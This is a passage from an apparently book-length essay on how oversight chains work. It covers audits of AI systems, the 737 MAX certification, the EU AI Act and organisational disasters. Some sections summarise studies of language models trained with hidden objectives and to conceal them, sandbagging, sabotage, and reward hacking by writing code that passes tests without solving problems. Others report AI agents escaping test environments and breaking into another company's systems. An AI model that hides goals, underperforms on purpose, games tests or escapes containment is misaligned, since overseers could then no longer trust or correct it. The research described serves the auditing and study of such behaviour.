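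An auditor of procedures examines how people in an organisation make decisions. They might ask who approves a new version of the tool and whether anyone retests it when a scanner changes, but they may never look at a scan. This work takes chain knowledge and some experience of how daily practice departs from written rules.

An auditor can also check a written claim, such as a manufacturer's statement that its tool finds 88% of bleeds. To do this, the auditor must know what evidence would show the claim to be false, and obtain it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls this verification, and uses "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system or organisation more generally. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, checked claims this way when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an Anthropic model.

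Passing one of these audits is little evidence of passing the others. In the scanner example, the auditor tested the model and got accurate results for images from the old software. If the auditor had also reviewed procedures and asked who would tell whom about a scanner update, they might have found the weakness before it did any harm.

### What each degree of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms for auditors' access. With black-box access, an auditor can choose inputs and see the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole system, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity, and can train it further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability a model gives to each possible answer. "Outside-the-box" access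 covers information about how people built and use the system, such as training data, code and internal test results. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to interview staff.

| Access | A failure it can reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Black-box | The tool misses bleeds on images from a new scanner, although its documentation says it works on all scanners |
| White-box | A language model still has a dangerous skill that it refuses to show |
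| Training data | The tool learned from the same scans that the auditor is using to test it, so its high score means little |
| Staff | Engineers sign the retest form without running the retest |

An auditor with only black-box access may never find the request that brings out the hidden skill, whereas one with white-box access can train the model on a few examples and see whether the skill appears. The weights don't show which scans a tool learned from, so an auditor usually needs the training data to find the test scans among them. No data set will show that engineers skip the retest. Auditors don't have to get these forms of access in this order, since they can interview engineers without having access to the model.

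Casper and colleagues give several reasons why black-box access is not enough. Auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they must guess which ones matter, and they miss failures that ordinary tests don't trigger. They also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks a model's harmful answers, for example, they can't tell what the model would do without it. The results depend on which questions the auditor chooses, and a developer who knows the questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Finally, explanations of a model's behaviour based only on its outputs are often unreliable.

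*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access reveals less of the company's proprietary information, works for any model design, and lets auditors test what the system does. These two positions are compatible, but neither establishes which audits need more than the minimum.

### The auditing game of 2025

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a secret objective and asked four teams to investigate the model. The teams did not know the objective or how the model was trained.

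The objective concerned reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on documents that described them as real. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes. The model also exploited others that its training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. They also trained it not to admit this aim.

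Three teams could examine the model's weights and search its training data. The fourth had no training data and could only send requests to the model and read its answers.

| Teams | Access | Found the objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | Weights and training data | All three |
| One | Requests and answers only | No |

The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, which contained the documents about reward models, and attacking the model in ways meant to produce revealing behavior. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret.

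The result supports Casper and colleagues, but there was only one black-box team, which may have been unlucky or less skilled. That team also lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from the game which mattered more. A real company's training data also might not contain documents that describe the problem so openly.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a rerun of the game with AI agents as the auditors. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for interpreting the model's internal activity and for searching its training data were essential to winning. But the researchers had developed the agents on this game, so the agents might do worse on a new one.

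### Tools and the skill to use them

A single planted objective can't show which tools work in general, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

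| What the agent could use | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus one of three black-box techniques, which the agent ran itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat plus the same techniques, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat plus a white-box technique meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The second and third rows involve the same access to the audited model, so the difference of about 20 percentage points comes from how well the auditor used that access. One technique was to have the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format. Left to itself, the agent never tried this in two thirds of the runs where it could have.

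On average, five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by nearly four points. Marks and colleagues' model had also learned about its objective from documents, which may be one reason interpretability tools worked so well on it.

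Sometimes a tool provided the right evidence, but the agent didn't recognize what it meant. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. A white-box tool showed internal features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have made the connection. The comparison doesn't show whether training data would have helped, because no agent had access to it.

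Human experts can do badly too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors examined five models, two of which hid their abilities during tests, and tried to identify those two. In the first phase, the auditors could study the models' answers and some of their internal activity. They identified one of the two and wrongly flagged all three models that hid nothing. Once they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, still fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

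Training on a single correct answer brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved the harmless models. Auditors can therefore find out what a model can do at its best more easily than they can tell whether it is hiding abilities.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) reports a more successful audit. An AI agent tested three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. A researcher who works on Anthropic's real audits then correctly identified each of the five as a saboteur or harmless within two hours. The agent's scores and summary reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

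The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements of their intentions, but lost it when summarising thousands of conversations. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The agent failed to preserve this evidence even though the test was fairly easy, since the saboteurs had no training in concealment. An auditor who receives only summaries could miss a failure that is plain in the original records.

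### When more data helps more than deeper access

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what deeper access adds to three kinds of audit. They trained small neural networks to do the auditing and varied how much of the audited model each network could access, how many examples it had and how large it was.

The first audit estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people. Seeing inside the model reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more examples reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was large enough. This makes sense because the estimate compares two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

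In another audit, a dishonest developer sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, no matter how many examples they had. Access to the model's internal activity helped considerably.

The last audit looked for lies by language models, with scores on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The auditing networks scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations but no view of the model's internal activity. They scored 0.92 with only 100 conversations and a view of one internal layer, and 0.98 with both the larger set of conversations and the internal view. But networks with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not trained on. An auditor could therefore have all the access they asked for and still be good only at finding failures they already know about.

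The rate at which a head-CT tool misses bleeds is an average of its outputs, much like the difference between two groups. To estimate it, an auditor would probably learn more from testing the tool on a few hundred well-chosen scans than from inspecting its weights.

### Security, secrets and dependence

Companies object that deeper access could let someone steal the model. A thief with the weights could run it without the company's safeguards. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run any analysis on the company's computers without being able to copy the weights, or work on site under a legal duty of secrecy. Brundage and colleagues also favour secure environments of this kind. By January 2026, one such environment had been tested with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in real use.

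Giving auditors access to a system can also expose trade secrets. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google asserted that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Goyal and colleagues point out that black-box access also carries risk, since people can use a model's answers to train a cheaper copy. An auditor who wants deeper access should have to explain why it is worth the exposure.

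A harder problem is that auditors depend on the companies they audit. After AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, there was only one outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried it out over six days in OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. Investigators in this position are only partly independent, because they can find only what the agreed questions lead to.

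OpenAI and Anthropic tried to control what outside auditors published, according to a Reuters report summarised in Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*. OpenAI said it made its cuts to protect confidential information. One proposed remedy is to place evaluators inside the companies. A letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton sets conditions for this, as reported in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Evaluators inside a company would see more but could also become more dependent on it. The terms will matter soon, because six companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

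### Four levels of assurance

Because auditors' access varies so much, two audits with the same favourable conclusion can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose AI:

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, answer probabilities, some internal documents | Staff not following written policy; any deliberate concealment |
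| 2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal records, some training data, staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

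They roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the top two. They recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

The levels mostly rank how little an auditor takes on trust, so a high level doesn't guarantee that anyone tested the right thing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the company, if it also runs riskier systems that the auditor never saw. They also describe "configuration drift", in which a model stays the same but its behaviour changes because someone changed the filters, tools or settings around it.

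They propose that each audit finding state the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when those conditions change. They want auditors to review what changes slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, and major changes as they happen. Automatic monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest. A hospital is unlikely to buy an audit on this scale for a head-CT tool, but listing the conditions under which a finding holds would cost almost nothing.

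### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have relied for decades on models that estimate, for instance, which borrowers will default. In 2011, American regulators issued SR 11-7, guidance on these models that asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could identify a model's limits and assumptions and get it changed. Effective challenge depended on these people's incentives, competence and influence.

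A bank's model validators often worked for the bank, but not for the teams that built or used the models. In an oversight chain they would count as reviewers. Outside auditors of AI may be just as competent and more independent, but they often have less influence because someone else has to act on their critical reports.

SR 11-7 also covered models that banks bought from suppliers who kept the code secret. Banks were to rely more on black-box testing for these models, varying the inputs and comparing the results with other models. It also called for banks to keep checking whether changes in their products, customers or markets meant a model needed adjusting. A model that predicts defaults well in a boom may do badly in a recession even if its code hasn't changed, much like the head-CT tool after the scanner update.

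On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced SR 11-7 with guidance aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). One of the three regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism" (regreport.info, *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026). The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving" (American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*). Effective challenge is still a good description of what a checker needs, but a bank can't use the new guidance to work out how to validate a new chatbot.

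### Auditing the head-CT tool after the scanner update

To find out whether the tool misses more bleeds on the new images, an auditor needs black-box access and the right scans. If the auditor had a reason to look at age, twenty bleeds in patients over eighty would be enough. A tool that still missed one in ten would miss five or more of the twenty only about 4% of the time, while a tool that missed four in ten would do so about 95% of the time. Someone would have to read about 300 scans of patients over eighty, or two months' worth, to find twenty bleeds. An auditor who sampled patients of all ages would need about 2,000 scans.

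A quicker test may be possible if the hospital still has the scanner's raw data for older scans with known bleeds. Technicians could process each scan with both the old and the new software, and the auditor could run both sets of images through the tool. Nobody would have to read the scans again, and a difference in the results would point to the new software. Seeing the tool's scores as well as its alerts would help, because a score can fall a long way without crossing the alert threshold.

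Nobody in the example had a reason to look at age. Information about the training data could have given the auditor one. If the tool had learned from very few sharp images of elderly patients, they would have been an obvious group to test. The weights might help explain why sharper images cause misses, but the auditor can leave the explanation and the repair to the manufacturer. The auditor can also leave individual patients' cases to the radiologists, and can hire independent readers instead of learning to read scans. But the auditor shouldn't let the manufacturer choose the test scans or assume the hospital's original reports are correct.

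No audit of one version of the tool can establish which scanner software the hospital will be running next month, whether someone will change the alert threshold, which patients will come in, or whether the radiologists will keep searching unflagged scans carefully. Confirming that the hospital still uses the audited version, as Brundage and colleagues propose from level 2 upwards, would not have revealed this failure, because the tool itself hadn't changed.

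The auditor could still have written that the results held only for images from the old scanner software, and that the hospital should retest the tool after any update. The engineer who knew when the update happened would then have had a reason to call the safety officer, if someone had shown the engineer that part of the report.

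## What regulators must understand when they rely on other people's tests

Regulators seldom test a product themselves. They work from results, summaries and incident reports. The company seeking approval has usually run the tests, chosen which results to submit and written the description of the system. A regulator can read these documents carefully and still miss whatever the company left out or didn't think important. The auditor's warning about the old scanner software, for example, would have helped the regulator, but it didn't reach them.

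Asking for more documents helps only if somebody on the regulator's staff can tell which ones matter. How much expertise that takes is disputed.

### Redoing the work, checking the process or knowing what to ask

On the most demanding view, a regulator should be able to redo the critical analysis, though it wouldn't repeat every test. For the few functions that could kill people, the regulator's own engineers would work out from the design what could go wrong, then compare their answer with the company's. This would make the regulator a backup check, because its verdict wouldn't depend on the company having thought of everything. The work would also keep its engineers in practice. But engineers who can do this are scarce, and approvals would take longer.

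Others think the regulator should check only the process: whether the company employs competent people, follows recognised standards, records hazards and fixes what it finds. The company knows its product far better than any official can, and a small agency can check the processes of many companies. Regulators can go further and let company employees approve parts of the design on their behalf. Most of the world's aviation authorities do this, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from NASA and ten national or regional aviation authorities. The panel thought even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays adequately involved.

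A middle view is that regulators must know enough to choose what to examine closely and to recognise an inadequate answer. An official who couldn't design a flight-control system might still ask what happens when a sensor fails, and notice that the reply covers only some of the cases. But officials can't choose to examine something they have barely heard of.

The 737 MAX is a good test of all these views because investigators have reconstructed in unusual detail who knew what.

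### A small function that grew

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an older aircraft. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS used readings from one of two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

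Boeing originally designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely fly. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote in 2020, says that four Boeing engineers whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf knew about this test. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, although no rule required Boeing to do so.

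Boeing mentioned MCAS to the FAA early, at meetings in 2012 and 2013, but emphasised the engines and other differences (Insurance Journal, 2020). In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A delegated engineer agreed with this. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737.

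In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser further at those speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and FAA officials who didn't know about the redesign agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Before the first crash, knowledge of MCAS was spread out like this:

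| Who | What they knew |
| --- | --- |
| Boeing's chief project engineer | Approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, could activate repeatedly, or had produced the ten-second test |
| Boeing's delegated engineers | Four knew about the ten-second test; one raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about repeated activation and false sensor readings |
| FAA test pilots | Knew that MCAS now worked at low speed |
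| Key FAA certification engineers | Did not know about the low-speed change |
| FAA officials responsible for pilot training | Did not know about it either |
| Airline pilots | Mostly did not know that MCAS existed |

The rows on the FAA's test pilots, engineers and training officials come from interviews by the Transportation Department's inspector general, reported in AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The Joint Authorities Technical Review likewise concluded that information about MCAS was "so fragmented" and went to such disconnected groups that it was difficult to recognise what the system could do.

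The pilots' knowledge was also fragmented. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight. An extra pilot in the cockpit recognised that the stabiliser was moving when it shouldn't and told the crew to use the switches that cut its electrical power, which saved the flight. That pilot presumably had never heard of MCAS and didn't need to, because the switches worked whatever the cause. But the captain reported only the warning messages, so the next day's crew didn't learn that the switches had worked.

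### Four questions the FAA could have asked

Boeing's safety case contained several weak points that a reasonably informed official might have found without redoing the analysis.

FAA guidance for test flights often allowed pilots one second to recognise a malfunction and three to react, and Boeing relied on those four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move a little over one degree before the pilot responded, which Boeing considered manageable. If the pilot took ten seconds to respond, it would move more than twice as far.

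An official could have doubted the four seconds without seeing Boeing's simulator result. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the guidance, and the three-second figure dated from decades earlier, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Research on automation complacency gave good reason to think crews no longer did. In a NASA study, airline pilots had also taken much longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the malfunction. But the official would have needed some knowledge of how people behave in cockpits, and the FAA had very few specialists in that subject on its certification staff.

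Regulators also need to know whether an analysis of the worst case covers the milder ones. Boeing had already found that it would be catastrophic if one angle sensor stopped working while the other gave false readings, so it didn't update the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS had made it much more dangerous for just one sensor to give false readings, and a single fault is more likely than two at once. Asking what would happen if only one sensor was wrong would have exposed the omission.

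Boeing's arithmetic deserved a question too. For a failure it classified as "hazardous", the target was a probability of no more than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by one in a thousand, a figure for how likely the aircraft was to be in certain flight conditions. The failure itself could then be as likely as one in ten thousand:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷.

The panel thought the FAA guidance behind the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights, not for calculating the risk of a failure. An official who knew where the figure came from could have objected without knowing anything about the software.

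Asking the last question takes almost no engineering knowledge. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's safety assessment covered revision C of the requirements for MCAS. Revision D added the low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Anyone who had the assessment and revision E could have asked why the assessment covered an earlier revision. Boeing would have answered that high speed was the critical case, so the assessment needed no revision. A regulator would need some expertise to find that answer inadequate, but at least the low-speed change would have come up.

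### Which view survives the 737 MAX

Checking the process was not enough. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, and that limitations in that process led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The process didn't require Boeing to update its safety assessment after a redesign. A better process would have, but somebody has to know the product to notice what a process leaves out.

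Redoing the analysis might have worked, since the panel believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. The FAA initially kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents, then delegated them to Boeing. The FAA office that oversaw all of Boeing's programmes had 45 people, 24 of them engineers. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people, or roughly sixty for each FAA engineer. The FAA could therefore redo only a small part of the work, and it had no particular reason to pick MCAS.

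The FAA might not have been able to understand MCAS from the documents Boeing submitted. After the Lion Air crash, the agency reviewed those documents and drafted a report. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, quotes the draft's conclusion that an independent reviewer "would not have been able to fully understand how MCAS worked" from the safety assessment. The report was still going through management review when the second aircraft crashed.

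A regulator's own test can still lack independence if the company helps to run it. When the FAA finally redid the work for the aircraft's return to service, it appointed an independent team to evaluate the redesigned MCAS, according to the agency's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). HSToday reports that the FAA also made the compliance decisions on the design changes itself. But Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

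The middle view is best supported, provided regulators get the relevant facts. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA engineers who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded a formal analysis, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a way the regulations had never considered. So the FAA seems to have had people able to recognise the problem, but they lacked the facts, partly because the FAA let Boeing say which changes were significant. Boeing didn't list MCAS, so the FAA concentrated on the engines, spoilers and landing gear.

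A regulator that relies on other people's tests should therefore have its own rule for what to examine closely. The rule might cover any software that can move a control surface without the pilot's command, which would have included MCAS whatever Boeing called it. The panel similarly recommended that manufacturers describe every functional change as early as possible, however minor they think the hazard.

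Technical experts also need their managers' support. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on the 787. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's delegated engineers, 39% of those who replied reported "undue pressure". These experts and engineers had the competence that banking regulators asked for under "effective challenge", but they did not always have the influence.

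### Reforms, and who is left to carry them out

Congress passed a law in December 2020 that strengthened the FAA's oversight. In September 2022 the FAA issued rules meant to guarantee the independence of delegated engineers, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted by Union College. Congress later added annual training for these engineers, the FAA told a House committee.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general made fourteen recommendations in 2021, and the FAA accepted all of them. In June 2026, seven years after the second crash, the inspector general still listed two as open. One was to update the rule that lets the manufacturer of a modified aircraft show compliance only for the parts it changed and the parts those changes affect. The panel had found this rule adequate for separate changes but not for their combined effects or their effects on the crew.

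Staffing remains a problem at the FAA. In March 2026, the department's deputy inspector general told the House that shortages of inspectors made it difficult to complete required inspections and "retain institutional knowledge" (Bloomberg Government, *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns*, 2026). Yamat (2026) reported that an audit of the FAA's oversight of maintenance at United Airlines found too few staff, high turnover and some improper use of virtual inspections in place of visits. An inspector on a video call sees what the airline points the camera at, so the company is again choosing the evidence.

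The FAA is an old agency that knows aviation well. AI regulators have to build the same level of expertise in a technology that changes much faster.

### What the EU AI Act asks each layer to know

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusual in spelling out what several layers of an oversight chain should understand:

| Layer | Articles | What they must understand or be able to find out | Applies from |
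| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operators of high-risk systems | 14 and 26 | The system's relevant abilities and limits, how to interpret its output, the risk of automation bias, and when to override or stop it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Assessment bodies | 31 | The relevant types of AI system, their data and the legal requirements | August 2025 |
| National authorities | 70 | AI technology, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, standards and law | August 2025 |
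| European Commission | 91 and 92 | Whatever it needs to judge whether providers of general-purpose models comply | August 2026 |

Article 14 mainly binds the company that supplies the system, which must design it so that its overseers can understand and override it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors these people catch, so a hospital could satisfy both on paper with a training course and a job description.

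Article 31 comes closest to the middle view of expertise. An assessment body may hand work to outside specialists, but it must keep enough competence in-house to evaluate what they did. It must also be independent of the company it assesses. Under one of the Act's assessment procedures, a body that isn't satisfied with the company's tests must carry out adequate tests itself. But for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, the company assesses its own system before selling it, with no outside body involved.

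National authorities face the highest standard. Article 70 requires them to have enough permanently available staff with "an in-depth understanding of AI technologies" and knowledge of the other fields in the table. It doesn't specify how many, but governments must report to the Commission every two years on whether their authorities' resources are adequate. Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming these authorities.

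Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and further information from the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind that underlies a chatbot. If the answers are insufficient to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask for access to the model, including its source code. Article 92 separately allows it to evaluate the most powerful models to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission can therefore redo the provider's analysis, but for compliance questions it must first recognise that an answer is inadequate.

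In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26. For the listed uses, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. For now, the upper layers have duties and powers under the Act, but the operators' rules that were supposed to support them do not yet apply.

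Even in full force, the Act might not catch the failure in the scanner example. Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the tool and to warn the supplier and the authority if it has reason to think the tool poses a risk. Nobody at the hospital had such a reason, so even an authority with excellent AI specialists would have received no warning. The authority could do better by asking the supplier, well before any failure, what outside the tool could change its performance and who would notice. If the supplier answered "a scanner update, and probably nobody", an official could see that this was inadequate without being able to read a scan.

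### Two people to confirm a match

Remote biometric identification systems recognise people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces from a station camera with a database. Under Article 14 of the Act, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

The Act requires the two people to verify the result "separately", but it doesn't specify that the second must not know the first one's verdict. Its introductory text suggests that it could be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications automatically. A log can show that two people clicked "confirm", but not that the second looked properly at the faces.

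The two checkers' errors are also likely to be correlated. The system searches the database for the face most like the one on camera, so its false matches tend to be people who really look alike. A second checker would be more useful with different evidence, such as proof of where the person was at the time.

The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

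### Brussels and Washington in late 2026

The Commission has started to use its new position. It reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models after AI agents got out of test environments at both companies, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

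In asking those questions, the Commission is in roughly the same position as the FAA when it met with Boeing after the first crash. The companies know how their test environments work, and the Commission will have to judge from their replies whether the containment was sound. It needs people who would notice if a reply described the barriers around a model but not the credentials or network connections the model had inside them.

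The United States is relying more on AI companies and their auditors. In September 2026, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six of the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

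The auditors are due a month before the standards, so the first auditors may have to agree with the companies on what to examine. That would repeat the arrangement in which Boeing identified its own significant changes. Outside auditors should be more independent than Boeing's delegated engineers were, but officials who rely on the auditors' reports will still need to know enough about the companies' systems to ask why an auditor examined one model and not another.

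## What each layer must tell the others

Each layer has to tell the others how far they can rely on its work, because a short, favourable report looks much the same whether its writer tested nearly everything or very little. An official who does not know that a second model exists cannot ask why the auditor examined only the first.

In practice, chain knowledge means knowing four things about another layer: what it checked, what it assumed, what it could not see, and what would make its conclusion void. The auditor of the head-CT tool could have covered all four in a short note:

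| | The auditor's note |
| --- | --- |
| Checked | The current version of the tool, on 1,000 scans that independent radiologists had read |
| Assumed | The hospital's list of its scanners and their software is complete |
| Could not see | How carefully radiologists read the scans that the tool doesn't flag |
| Void if | Anyone changes the tool, its alert threshold or the scanners' software |

The safety officer could check the list of scanners in an afternoon, but would need a test such as planted scans to find out how carefully the radiologists read. The engineer who schedules scanner updates needs only the last line. Information about a layer is worth passing on if it would change what the recipient does.

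Notes like this are easy to write, yet organisations keep losing the information that would go into them.

### How warnings get lost

*The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) examines public inquiries into three British disasters. In one, at Hixon in Staffordshire in January 1968, an express train hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer over an automatic level crossing, and eleven people died. The crossing gave road users 24 seconds' warning of a train, but the transporter needed about a minute to cross. A roadside notice told drivers of very slow vehicles to phone the signalman first, but neither the driver nor the police escort did.

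The railway knew about the 24 seconds and the haulage firm knew how slowly its transporter moved, but nobody put the two facts together in time. Turner found a similar pattern in all three disasters. Events that don't fit people's beliefs about a danger accumulate unnoticed, sometimes for years, and he called this the incubation period. Each group acts fairly sensibly on the information it has. Collecting other groups' information takes time and money, so people do it only when they see a reason to. Organisations also tended to dismiss complaints from outsiders. At Aberfan in Wales, residents had complained about a tip of colliery waste before it slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966, killing 144 people.

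The scanner update fits Turner's account well, since the radiologists had the corrections and an engineer had the date. But Turner studied only disasters, and information is scattered in every large organisation on ordinary days too. We can't tell from his cases how often scattered information leads to harm, or which pieces someone should have brought together.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes warnings that went through the proper channels but lost their force on the way. Engineers reported the Space Shuttle's O-ring trouble at successive reviews. Each higher level had more of the Shuttle to consider and so received a shorter presentation, until a long technical argument had become an accepted risk. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the division of work, the hierarchy and the specialised language keep people from learning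 things that nobody is trying to hide.

On the night before the Challenger launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers reversed this advice during a teleconference with NASA. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice. According to Vaughan, the NASA managers on the call thought they had settled the matter at their own level and had no duty to report it to their superiors. Others blame managers for caring too much about the schedule. Either way, the top officials couldn't tell that there had been a dispute.

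The warnings disappeared when people condensed the reports, so more reports would not have helped much. The AI auditing agent described earlier lost its evidence of sabotage in the same way when it summarised thousands of conversations. A summary for a higher layer should therefore keep any serious disagreement, even if the people below consider it resolved.

Jens Rasmussen, whose levels of control Leveson built on, was more concerned with information from the work. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he argues that people at every level keep looking for cheaper and easier ways to do their jobs, which gradually moves the work towards the limit of what is safe. Each change may look harmless to the person making it, because the remaining safety margin also depends on what everyone else has changed. Upper levels send down laws and instructions, but they can control the work only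 if they find out how people actually do it.

One of his cases is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. The captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge, and company orders let captains assume that a ship was ready for sea unless someone reported a problem, which nobody did. Captains had asked the company for an indicator light, which would have shown whether the doors were open without anyone having to report it.

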